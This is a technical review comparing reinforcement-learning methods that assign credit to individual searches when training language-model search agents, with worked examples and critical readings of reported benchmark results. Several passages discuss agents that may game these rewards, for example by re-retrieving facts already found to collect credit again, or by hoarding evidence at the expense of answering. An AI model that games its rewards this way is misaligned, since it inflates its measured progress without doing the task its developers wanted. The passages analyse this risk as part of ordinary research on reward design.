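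Suppose only one of five rollouts finds anything new on its second search. Its ℓ is +1.79 (using the sample standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues do), which adds at least 0.89 to its query's advantage. If all five answers were wrong, the outcome advantage is 0, so the query becomes more likely. If two other rollouts were correct, this one has an outcome advantage of −0.73, but its query's total advantage is still at least +0.16, so training makes the query more likely even though the rollout's answer was wrong.

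They trained a 4B model with each combination and tested it on 3,197 questions from the usual seven sets. The table gives average token F1.

| Evidence signal | Whole-rollout credit | Local credit |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward alone) | 51.25 | 51.25 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Local coverage credit did best, scoring 3.1 points higher than the outcome reward alone. It added 4.8 points on multi-hop questions and 1.2 on single-hop ones, and raised the score on all seven sets. Even whole-rollout credit helped here, though it did not in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, who gave the bonus only to rollouts with wrong answers.

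The ranking of the three signals is much less certain. The two kinds of coverage differed at any point in only 310 of 7,680 training rollouts (4%), yet the agents trained on them with local credit finished 1.4 points apart. Such a rare difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so some of it may be luck. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and they used the seven test sets to guide development decisions.

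### Shuffled credit and zero-variance groups

Extra credit might help just by adding signal, regardless of which query receives it. To test this, Huang and colleagues shuffled the local credit between rollouts of the same question, so a query could receive the credit earned by another rollout's query at the same search number. The total credit stayed the same. They also tested applying credit only to zero-variance groups, and only to the other groups.

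| Where the local credit goes | Coverage, F1 | Answer match, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| To the search that earned it, in every group | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Only in groups with different answer scores | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only in zero-variance groups | 52.07 | 51.32 |

Shuffling lowered scores by 2.1 points for coverage and 3.1 for answer match, which left answer match below the outcome reward alone. This is the study's best evidence that credit has to go to the right search.

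More surprisingly, most of the benefit here came from groups in which the answers already differed in score, whereas Ma and colleagues found that partial credit was needed only in groups where every rollout failed. Zero-variance groups, in which all rollouts score the same, probably benefit less because their rollouts often retrieve equally little. In a sample of 332 such groups, coverage with prerequisites separated the rollouts in only 63, and answer match in 49. Rewarding evidence can't help much with a question if no rollout finds any. The comparison is imperfect because limiting credit to some groups also reduces the total amount of credit.

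Huang and colleagues then asked whether the best agent had become better at finding evidence or at using it. On 1,200 further questions with annotated evidence, mean coverage rose from 27.5% with the outcome reward alone to 32.0% with local coverage credit, while the number of searches barely changed (2.45 and 2.55 per question). The number of questions for which the agent found no evidence fell from 616 to 551. But at equal coverage, the two agents had similar F1 scores. The gain therefore seems to come from better retrieval, which makes sense because the extra credit applies only to queries. The two agents may have reached a given level of coverage on different questions, so this comparison doesn't rule out a small improvement in using evidence.

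### Following a citation back to its search

On the live web, the agent may find the right fact on a page that nobody annotated. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent cite its sources. Each training question comes with a graph of the hidden names the agent must discover and the relations between them. After each rollout, GPT-5.1 checks which of these names and relations the cited pages support. Each supported name or relation is worth 0.03, split equally among the pages that support it. A page's share goes to the search or page visit where its address first appeared.

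These amounts add up to a credit c for each step, with a limit of 0.10. STAMP then changes the step's advantage to

A · (1 + c) if A is positive, or A · (1 − c) if A is negative

For the perfume question, suppose the first search found the only cited page that names Spears and connects her to Curious, and so has a credit of 0.06. Its advantage might rise from +1.22 to +1.29 in a successful rollout, and from −0.82 to −0.77 in a failed one. Useful searches in failed rollouts are still discouraged, but less strongly. A zero-variance group still provides no training signal. A rollout that runs out of turns before writing an answer cites nothing, so its searches get no credit.

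Xu and colleagues trained a 30B model and tested it on BrowseComp, its Chinese-language counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and xbench-DS, another set of difficult search tasks.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| STAMP | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73.0 |
| Credit every step that meets a supporting page | 19.2 | 31.1 | 71.0 |
| Match strings instead of using a judge | 15.6 | 26.6 | 65.0 |
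| Credit of 0.01 per item | 17.8 | 29.4 | 69.0 |
| Limit of 0.15 per step | 16.3 | 27.7 | 65.0 |

STAMP beat GRPO on all three benchmarks, but the last two rows are a reason for caution. GRPO is STAMP with a credit of zero, so a credit of 0.01 should score between the two. It scored below both on all three. Either the method works only within a narrow range of settings or scores vary by several points from run to run. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

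STAMP also improved results when added to a reward for the evidence in a whole rollout. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards a rollout for identifying the hidden names, citing support for them and connecting them to the answer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with this reward scored 18.3 on BrowseComp, slightly below GRPO, and 20.5 when they added STAMP.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains from STAMP in *EG-GRPO*. They trained 30B agents with their own data and got 10.3 on BrowseComp and 22.4 on BrowseComp-ZH with GRPO, and 10.8 and 24.1 with STAMP. Their own method, EG-GRPO, scored 11.1 and 26.1. It compares searches by agents that have found the same evidence so far, because two agents on their second search may be in quite different positions if only one of them has already identified Spears. When there are too few of these searches, it compares agents that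 have found the same number of facts, and if there are still too few, it compares all searches for the question. For a 4B agent, this matching added 3.4 points on BrowseComp-ZH and almost nothing on BrowseComp, and it lowered the score on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, by 1.2 points.

### Working back from a known answer

Many existing questions have an answer but no record of the evidence. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs that evidence with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gets the question and the correct answer, then searches the web for the facts that connect them. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, it recovered six clues, including that ceramides are the key ingredient, that L'Oréal bought the brand, and that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904.

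The same model then scores every turn of every rollout against these clues. Each turn starts at 1.0, so reasonable exploration isn't penalized. It gains 0.8 for each clue it finds or verifies and 0.4 for correctly ruling out a wrong candidate, and loses 0.8 for wrongly dismissing a clue. A correct final answer adds 1.0 and a wrong one subtracts 1.0. The total can't go below 0 or above 2.

In one failed attempt at the CeraVe question, the agent linked ceramides to the brand on turn 22 and scored 1.8. On turn 35 it confirmed two clues, which would have scored 2.6 but was capped at the maximum of 2.0. On turn 56 it dropped CeraVe for a wrong candidate and scored 0.2, and its wrong answer on turn 64 scored 0.

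Lu and colleagues first use the scores to weight an imitation stage, so that the model learns more from good turns than from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the scores then replace the outcome reward. A turn's advantage is its own normalised score plus a quarter of the next turn's, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on. The final answer's score reaches a search three turns earlier with a weight of only 1/64. In a rollout of 64 turns, most searches are therefore rewarded largely for the quality of the clues, and whether the final answer was right has practically no effect on them.

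Starting from the same imitation-trained model, the 4B agent scored 37.3% on BrowseComp when trained with the clue-based scores and 33.5% when trained with ordinary GRPO. The clue-based version also led on the other four benchmarks, by 2.0 to 5.0 points. Both versions worked without context management, which clears the accumulated history when it grows too long and lets the agent carry on. Adding it raised the clue-based agent's BrowseComp score to 55.3%, but this higher score is little evidence about credit assignment. In the imitation stage, weighting the turns raised the BrowseComp score from 28.5% to 30.8%. These are averages over three test runs, which don't show how much the results would vary if one trained the agents again.

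The scoring looks risky because a turn earns 0.8 for verifying a clue, and the published rules don't stop the agent from earning it again for the same clue. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward in *Clearing the FoG*, using agents that query a database of facts. When they rewarded only the first retrieval of each fact, 8.6% of queries retrieved a fact the agent already had. When they rewarded every retrieval, that share rose to 29.4%, and coverage of the needed evidence fell from 58.6% to 52.2%. ABSeeker's rollouts became longer than the GRPO agent's. Lu and colleagues interpret this as better exploration, but they don't report how often the agent checked the same clue twice.

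### What the labels cost and what they miss

Evidence labels used to be expensive. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) explains that crowdworkers produced them for older multi-hop datasets by writing questions over chains of documents and marking the supporting paragraphs. Researchers can now build the question from the evidence, which makes the labels a by-product. These questions are less natural. Every question in Huang and colleagues' dataset begins "What is the name of", but their gains still carried over to questions written by people.

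Judging the rollouts can cost more than labelling the questions. String and passage matching are almost free, but STAMP's judge reads up to 15 cited pages per rollout, and ABSeeker's judge scores every turn. ABSeeker's reinforcement-learning stage used 1,000 questions with eight rollouts each and up to 200 turns per rollout, so one pass could require up to 1.6 million judgements. The judges also make mistakes. In a manual check of 200 rollouts, GPT-5.1 judged 96% of names and 97% of relations correctly. In a check of only 67 facts, the cheaper judge in EG-GRPO was right 91% of the time about whether the agent had found the fact.

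No set of labels covers every good route to an answer. One of Huang and colleagues' questions asks where a certain film historian has been a professor since 1966. On its third search, the agent trained on outcomes alone found a passage that identified him as Robert A. Rosenstone and named Caltech. It answered correctly, with a coverage of 1/2. The agent trained with coverage credit found the same passage on its first search, then searched again and retrieved the annotated career passage, which brought its coverage to 1. Its first query was better, but its second search earned as much credit as the first even though it already had the answer. A judge that reads pages can accept a source nobody listed, but it still checks for the listed facts, so an agent that identifies Rosenstone by another route may miss out on credit.

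A search can also earn credit for a page that merely mentions the answer. Answer match still raised F1 by 2.3 points in the fixed Wikipedia experiments. On the live web, STAMP with string matching scored 3.3 points below plain GRPO on BrowseComp. The two tests aren't equivalent, because STAMP's matcher looked for names and relation keywords as well as the final answer. But whole web pages are much longer than the 100-word passages in the Wikipedia index, so a string is more likely to appear in them by accident.

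### When the agent collects evidence and doesn't use it

If the reward for finding evidence is large enough, an agent may collect evidence at the expense of answering. Luo and colleagues varied the weight of evidence credit relative to the outcome. On GAIA, their 4B agent scored 34.7 with no evidence credit, 45.9 with a weight of 0.5 and 37.2 with a weight of 1. Scores on the other four benchmarks also peaked at 0.5, but by smaller margins. *SIGHT* (2026) limits this risk by giving a reward of 0.2 for evidence only when the final answer receives none. The answer must also appear in the evidence the agent extracts, not just in the raw search results.

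How serious the problem is depends on where agents usually fail. Ma and colleagues' agent answered correctly in only 28% of the rollouts that had retrieved the answer, which suggests that using evidence is harder than finding it. That figure probably exaggerates the difficulty, since it counts irrelevant passages as evidence and answers like "Wilhelm Röntgen" as failures. *EchoSpec* (2026) suggests instead that finding evidence is harder. In its tests of three agents, pages that echoed one another crowded the search results. With eight echoes instead of one, the share of rollouts that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% to 20–31%. Agents that reached it weighed it well, so rewarding retrieval would be the right remedy in that setting.

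A search can also be rewarded directly for how the agent uses the retrieved text. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares how likely the model is to write its next reasoning and query with the retrieved text visible and with it hidden, and gives a positive reward if the text made them more likely. This needs no evidence labels, but it measures only whether a page influenced the agent, so it can also reward a search that returns a misleading page.

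## How else can credit for each search be estimated?

Training software can also estimate the value of a search without evidence labels by tracking how likely the model is to give the right answer, comparing several attempts at the same question, or having a second model judge each turn.

### The model's own belief

If a search helps, the right answer should become more likely afterwards. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a reward. After each turn, their method, IGPO, calculates how likely the model would be to write the reference answer if it had to answer at once. The reward for a turn is the rise in the log-probability:

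rₜ = log π(answer | text up to turn t) − log π(answer | text up to turn t − 1)

The software averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens, so a long answer doesn't count for more than a short one. It then normalises these rewards across all the searches in the group, and normalises the final answers' scores separately. A turn's advantage is its own normalised reward plus those of all later turns, including the answer.

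Suppose an agent runs three searches for the perfume question. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns assume that search rewards in the group have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. They also assume that two of the five rollouts are correct, so a right answer is worth +1.22 and a wrong one −0.82.

| Turn | Probability of "McComb, Mississippi" afterwards | Reward | Advantage if the answer is right | Advantage if it is wrong |
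|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.02 | | | |
| Search 1 finds Spears | 0.10 | +1.61 | +2.51 | +0.47 |
| Search 2 finds her birthplace | 0.80 | +2.08 | +1.70 | −0.34 |
| Search 3 looks up McComb | 0.80 | 0 | +0.42 | −1.62 |
| Answer | | | +1.22 | −0.82 |

GRPO would give all four turns +1.22 in the correct rollout and −0.82 in the wrong one. IGPO ranks the pointless third search below the two useful ones, but still encourages it in the correct rollout. In the wrong rollout, IGPO discourages the search that found the birthplace, because the useless search and wrong answer that followed both lower its credit.

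The rewards usually differ between rollouts even when every answer is wrong, so the agent can still learn from a zero-variance group. The software adds one copy of the reference answer per turn to the end of the rollout and makes each copy attend only to the text up to its own turn, so a single pass through the model scores them all. This adds about 0.02 seconds to each training step, less than 0.02% of the total time.

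Wang and colleagues trained agents with live Google searches and report average token F1 on the usual seven test sets:

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

These gains are very large, and later evidence suggests that they don't always appear. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen3 models with both methods. Average exact match at 4B was 0.369 with IGPO and 0.371 with GRPO, and at 8B it was 0.401 with IGPO and 0.388 with GRPO. The 3B baseline of 32.3 also looks low, since Wu and colleagues got 49.6 from GRPO with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, although the two set-ups weren't identical.

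IGPO depends heavily on the reference answer. One training question asks who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, but the reference answer is a different author, so the search received a reward of −0.81. GRPO would also mark the final answer wrong, but IGPO penalises the search directly too. Wang and colleagues say that such questions were common in the training data and were the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions.

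IGPO also measures belief with the model it is training, so the same search can earn a different reward after an update. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this with a frozen reference model. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the policy that is either frozen or refreshed from time to time.

### Belief without a reference answer

Self-Induced Outcome Potential (SIOP), the method of Hu and colleagues, replaces the reference answer with the answers that the agent itself gives. The agent attempts a question several times, and a small language model groups answers that mean the same thing. Each group of answers, or cluster, gets a weight q that depends on its share of the rollouts, m, and on how strongly the retrieved text supports it, s:

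q is proportional to m · exp(ηs)

where η sets how much the support matters. Suppose three of five rollouts answer "Houston, Texas" and two answer "McComb, Mississippi". Going by frequency alone, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the support scores are 0.1 for Houston and 0.7 for McComb, and η is 1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. Evidence can therefore overturn a wrong majority, though only if the retrieved text clearly favours the other answer.

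The reward for a turn has the same form as IGPO's, multiplied by the weight:

rₜ = q · [log p(cluster | text up to turn t) − log p(cluster | text up to turn t − 1)]

The cluster here is the one containing the rollout's own answer. A search that raises a Houston rollout's confidence in Houston therefore earns a positive reward, but a smaller one than a search that raises a McComb rollout's confidence in McComb by the same amount. The final turn also earns a reward proportional to q.

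| Training | Uses reference answers? | 4B, exact match | 8B, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 0.371 | 0.388 |
| IGPO | Yes | 0.369 | 0.401 |
| Reward the most common answer (TTRL) | No | 0.344 | 0.374 |
| Reward answers by frequency (EMPO) | No | 0.353 | 0.377 |
| SIOP | No | 0.360 | 0.388 |

SIOP comes impressively close to GRPO without using any correct answers. The evidence that this is due to crediting turns individually is weaker. When Hu and colleagues kept the same rewards but gave every turn their total, the 4B model's average score fell from 0.360 to 0.351. The whole drop comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the three datasets they trained on. On the other six test datasets, the version without separate credit for each turn was slightly better on average.

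### Actions taken from the same state

Other methods need only the outcome reward, but look for places where two attempts did different things in the same situation. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, call their method GiGPO. It keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout and adds a second one for each step:

A(step) = A(rollout) + ω · (R − mean R of all steps taken from the same state)

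R is the final reward, discounted by the number of steps still to come, and ω is 1 in the experiments. One version also divides the difference by the standard deviation.

Suppose two attempts at a shopping task both reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the second item, goes back, opens the first item and buys it, which is correct. In the second, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the returns from the results page are 0.90 for opening the first item, 0.73 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting their mean of 0.54 gives step advantages of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. Opening the wrong item still gets some credit because the agent went back and bought the right one, but it gets less than opening the right item.

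Finding the matching states and comparing them added about 0.54 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 363 seconds. This is an overhead of 0.15%, although the paper gives it as under 0.002%. In tests with a 7B model and three random seeds, the version without division by the standard deviation raised success from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.2% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. *ARLArena* later found a similar advantage over GRPO on household tasks but none on WebShop.

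GiGPO works well in environments like ALFWorld because states recur. During training on ALFWorld, over 65% of the states appeared more than once within a group of eight attempts. An agent can reach the same kitchen by many routes, and the route has little effect on what it should do next.

A search agent's state is harder to define, because what it should do next depends on everything it has read. Two rollouts start from the same question, but their histories differ as soon as one searches for "Curious perfume singer" and the other for "who is behind Curious fragrance". If GiGPO matches only states with identical histories, it will find almost no matches after the first turn. Steps without a match get a step advantage of zero, so GiGPO then does little more than GRPO.

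*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that GiGPO needs a rule for deciding whether two states are equivalent. For search, every such rule has a drawback. Matching agents that have just read the same page ignores what else they have found, so an agent that has already found Spears's birthplace could be compared with one that hasn't. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning, but then someone has to choose a similarity threshold. EG-GRPO matched agents that had found the same evidence, which again requires labels.

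*RELACE* (2026) combines state matching with hindsight. Once the outcome is known, a frozen copy of the policy calculates how likely each action was, both without and with information about the outcome. The change in likelihood estimates how relevant the action was, and the method weights the returns by this estimate before comparing them across matched or similar states.

### Branching to create a shared state

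*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes Tree-GRPO, which makes rollouts branch from the same point instead of relying on them to meet by chance. The agent first writes M complete rollouts for a question. The software then picks N random turns in each one, and the agent continues from each of those turns in a new direction. Each original rollout and its branches form a tree. After L rounds of branching, there are M(LN + 1) rollouts.

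A branch starts about halfway through on average, so it costs about half as much as a full rollout. If a full rollout costs B, the total is

M · B · (1 + LN/2)

The published formula omits M from the branching term, but the experiments' budgets include it. With two trees, two branches each and one round, the agent gets six rollouts on a budget that would otherwise cover four.

Tree-GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its tree and against all the rollouts for the question, then adds the two advantages. Suppose two of the three rollouts in the first tree are correct and all three in the second are wrong:

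| Rollout | Within its tree | Across both trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree, correct | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| First tree, wrong | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Second tree, wrong | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The wrong rollout in the first tree gets three times as much blame as those in the second, because other attempts with the same opening succeeded. The blame also falls mostly where it should, on the turns after the branches split. Advantages within a tree sum to zero, so they roughly cancel on any text that all three rollouts share. The cancellation isn't exact, because Tree-GRPO divides each rollout's update by its length.

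For a 3B model with a budget of four rollouts per question, average exact match on the four multi-hop sets was as follows:

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| GRPO with four separate rollouts | 31.8 |
| Tree, comparison across trees only | 33.8 |
| Tree, comparison within trees only | training collapsed |
| Tree, both comparisons | 36.8 |

About two of the five points therefore came from generating more rollouts within the same budget, and the other three from comparing siblings. Three rollouts per tree were too few to give a stable baseline when rollouts were compared only within their tree. With seven per tree and twice the budget, this comparison alone trained without collapsing and reached 34.6.

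The benefit varied a lot between models. On the same multi-hop sets, Tree-GRPO gained 10.1 points with a 3B Llama model, 3.5 with a 14B Qwen model and 1.4 with a 7B one. GRPO's score fell slightly when its budget doubled from four rollouts to eight, so differences of about a point may be noise. On BrowseComp, where Ji and colleagues lacked suitably hard training questions, a 14B agent improved only from 2.4 to 2.6.

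Random branching uses much of its rollout budget on turns that have little effect on the outcome. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the rise in the answer's probability, as in IGPO, to decide which unfinished rollouts to extend.

### Pages that recur in successful attempts

Two agents with quite different histories may still read the same page. Pang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ICA*, use these pages to assign credit on the live web. For each page or search result that turns up in a group of rollouts, they calculate

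Δ = success rate of rollouts that found it − success rate of the rest

ICA applies the same subtraction as the grounding gap, but to each page separately. If four of eight rollouts found a page, and three of those four were correct compared with one of the other four, the page scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. ICA selects the top 10% of pages, excluding any without a positive score. A turn earns 1 if it returned any selected page and 0 otherwise, and the software normalises this value against other turns that used the same tool. The final answer gets its own advantage. The method needs no labels or further searches, but it needs a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts.

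The score measures a page's association with success, so a page that contributed nothing can still score highly. On the perfume question, the agents most likely to open an article about the town of McComb are those that have already found the answer. The article would then appear mainly in successful rollouts and receive a high score, and training would encourage the unnecessary third search.

Pang and colleagues tested the scores by having a model answer questions using only a small share of the retrieved pages. It was right 71.0% of the time with the highest-scoring pages, 58.2% with random ones and 50.2% with the lowest-scoring. The ranking therefore helps identify which pages matter, even if it doesn't identify causes.

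An 8B agent trained with ICA scored 69.9% on GAIA, compared with 60.2% when trained with GSPO, which uses one importance ratio per sequence. The test has 103 questions, so the difference is ten correct answers. ICA also computes the ratio separately for each turn and penalises a wrong answer less after a longer attempt, from nearly −1 for a very short attempt to 0 for one that fills the whole context window. Either change might account for some of the gain, and the second gives a failing agent a reason to keep going.

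### A second model as judge

A judge model can rate a search even when no other rollout retrieved the same page. *CriticSearch* (2025) uses a separate reasoning model to rate each search, after the rollout ends, by how useful it was to the final answer. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), this model stays frozen during training and is given the whole rollout and the reference answer. Its ratings become rewards for each turn, so that informative searches become more likely and redundant or misleading ones less likely.

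Judging a search in hindsight is easier but can be unfair. A sensible search may return nothing because the index lacks the right page. A judge given the answer may then rate the search as a waste, even though the agent had no way to detect that the page was missing when it chose the query.

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, are more cautious about the judge. Their method, CW-GRPO, uses it only to divide up the advantage that GRPO has already calculated. For each search turn in a correct rollout, the judge answers two yes-or-no questions: did the search return new and relevant evidence, and was the reasoning sound? A turn contributes only if both answers are yes. With S search turns, each turn's advantage is

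A(turn) = A(rollout) · c · S

where the weights c add up to 1. In the experiments, the contributing turns share the weight equally and the others get none. If the perfume rollout has an advantage of +1.22 and the judge accepts the first two of its three searches, those two get 1.22 × ½ × 3 = +1.83 each and the third gets 0. The answer keeps its +1.22.

Every search in a failed rollout gets the same blame. Wang and colleagues argue that failures are too ambiguous to blame on particular searches, because the agent may have searched sensibly for something the index didn't contain. In successful rollouts, however, a judge decides which searches get credit. If the judge never credits a certain kind of useful search, that search gets nothing when the rollout succeeds and full blame when it fails, so training will discourage it.

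The judge, OpenAI's open 120B model, agreed with human annotators about 95% of the time on 97 search turns. Only correct rollouts need judging, but with 128 rollouts per training step and up to nine searches in each, there could be as many as 1,152 turns to assess per step. The reported gain is modest for that much judging. Average exact match rose from 29.88 to 31.38 for an 8B model and from 21.00 to 22.31 for a 1.7B model. The test used 400 questions that a much larger model had failed, with four attempts at each, so the 8B gain is equivalent to six more correct answers out of 400.

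*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the judge even less, using it only to pick out a stretch of the rollout that may have been decisive. The agent then continues from there several times, and the results of those attempts, rather than the judge's assessment, determine the credit. The extra attempts require more searches.

### An evaluator that keeps up with the agent

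A frozen judge may become less reliable as the agent learns to search in new ways. *OASES* (2026) therefore trains the evaluator along with the agent. The evaluator tries to answer the original question from the text so far, and the software grades its attempt by the same rule as the final answer. If gₜ is the grade after turn t, the turn earns

rₜ = α · (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

With exact-match grading and α set to 1, the three searches on the perfume question might receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0, because the evaluator can answer correctly only after the second search finds the birthplace. The first search, which identified Spears, receives no reward even though the second depended on it. IGPO would reward the first search, because it tracks the probability of the correct answer and not just whether an attempted answer is right.

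*PiCA* (2026) raises a related objection to scoring turns in isolation, which is that the value of a search depends on the searches before it. A query for Spears's birthplace is useful once the agent knows she is the singer, but close to a random guess before then. PiCA treats the rollout as cumulative progress toward the answer and identifies **pivot steps**, the points at which the agent's information peaks. It bases the guidance for each turn on the steps that led to it. The largest gain the paper reports over competing methods is 15.2%.

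### Which extra rewards are safe?

PiCA's rewards build on a much older theory. An added reward is meant to help an agent learn, but it may also change what the agent should do, as a large reward for collecting evidence can. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ can then earn an extra

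F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, without any change in which policy is best. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, apart from simply rescaling the original reward.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. The extra rewards in a rollout then add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. Every attempt at a question starts from the same state, so if every finished rollout has a potential of 0, the total is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that leaves a state and returns to it loses any extra reward it gained along the way. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward design to rewards that were not differences in potential. Rewarding a search agent each time it retrieves the same fact has the same flaw.

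IGPO comes close to meeting the condition, with the log-probability of the right answer as the potential. In the example, the potential rises from −3.91 to −0.22 over three searches, so the agent receives 3.69. The theorem also requires the answer turn to add the remaining 0.22, which would bring the potential to 0 and the total to 3.91. An agent that learned nothing from its searches would then receive nothing for them and 3.91 for answering, the same total. IGPO leaves out this last step, so the two agents receive 3.69 and 0. It therefore rewards the agent for being well informed as well as for being right. Many developers would want that, but it can also make an extra search worthwhile only to raise the model's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 99%.

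**Group normalisation** weakens the guarantee further. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean once per rollout, which doesn't favour any behaviour. IGPO subtracts a mean from every search's reward and then adds up the results, so a rollout with five searches loses the mean five times. In the example, this takes 0.80 off each search's reward. If the searches in a group lowered the model's confidence on average, the mean would be negative, and subtracting it would reward even a useless search. Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the guarantee, because the standard deviation changes with every group. If it were constant, it would only rescale the potential, and a rescaled potential is still a potential.

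| Method | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|
| IGPO | Partly: its rewards are changes in potential, but it omits the final step and normalises each search |
| SIOP | No: the potential at each turn depends on the answer the agent gives later |
| OASES | Nearly, before normalisation, if the evaluator's last grade equals the agent's |
| PiCA | By design, but normalising each turn would cause the same problem |
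| GiGPO, Tree-GRPO | The theorem doesn't apply, because they add no reward and only compare outcomes differently |
| CW-GRPO | The theorem doesn't apply, because it rescales advantages, and it can discourage useful searches |
| ICA, CriticSearch | No: they reward turns directly |

The theorem on potential-based rewards requires each state to have a single potential. SIOP doesn't meet this requirement, because two rollouts with identical text so far can have different potentials if one will end in Houston and the other in McComb. Hu and colleagues call SIOP potential-based because its rewards cancel in pairs, but the theorem requires more than that. Setting α to 1 in OASES makes the total reward about twice the final grade, minus the starting grade. The starting grade is the same for every attempt, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

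One way to remove IGPO's penalty for each search would be to add up the raw rewards before subtracting the average total for rollouts at the same turn. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but they did compare normalising search and answer rewards jointly and separately, using plain probabilities instead of logarithms. Normalising them separately scored 0.7 points higher at 7B. The theorem doesn't show which version trains the better agent, because it describes the best possible policy, and a run of a few hundred steps may end far from it.

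## Do step-level rewards beat a single final reward in controlled tests?

Most evidence for step-level rewards comes from the researchers who proposed them, and each group used its own questions, prompt, search index and version of the baseline. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues removed many of these differences by running four methods in one codebase. One used only the outcome reward, as in Search-R1. The other three were IGPO, which rewards a search for making the right answer more likely; GiGPO, which compares actions taken from similar states; and Tree-GRPO, which compares attempts that branch from a shared opening.

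All four trained on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with eight rollouts per question and at most four turns. The test used 4,125 questions from five datasets, and each agent attempted every question four times. Zhao and colleagues tried three Qwen models and two formats for tool calls, JSON and the simpler Search-R1 tags. The base model couldn't write JSON reliably, which left five combinations of model and format. The table gives average exact match.

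| Model and tool-call format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, JSON | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base, tags | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The outcome reward came first in three of the five rows, by 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points, and lost the other two by 3.0 and 1.7 points. None of the step-level methods beat its average of 44.4 over all five rows. GiGPO tied it, while Tree-GRPO averaged 42.6 and IGPO 38.7.

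The immediate cause of IGPO's worst result, 29.70 on the base model, was that the agent had settled into making exactly one search per question. It still had the best PopQA score of the four (43.3), because those questions usually need a single fact. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 35.0, against 63.4 for the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model follows instructions too poorly for its answer probabilities to measure what a search has contributed. That may be right, but it can't be the full explanation, because IGPO also did badly on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with JSON.

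The comparison is not fully controlled. Zhao and colleagues used different learning rates for different methods to keep training from collapsing. IGPO graded final answers with token F1, while the outcome-reward agent trained on exact match. Zhao and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, and averaging four attempts per question reduces only the randomness from sampling at test time.

Another of their experiments suggests that the ranking is fragile. When they doubled the number of questions per batch from 32 to 64 for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct with tags, the outcome reward's score rose from 39.6 to 44.9, while Tree-GRPO fell from 41.3 to 38.3 and went from best method to worst. The ranking was more stable for Qwen3-8B with JSON, where the outcome reward came first at all five batch sizes tested, although its lead was under half a point at two.

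### Training questions with no evidence to find

Zhao and colleagues found that the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia was missing 295,331 of the supporting documents listed in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 (37%) lacked retrievable evidence.

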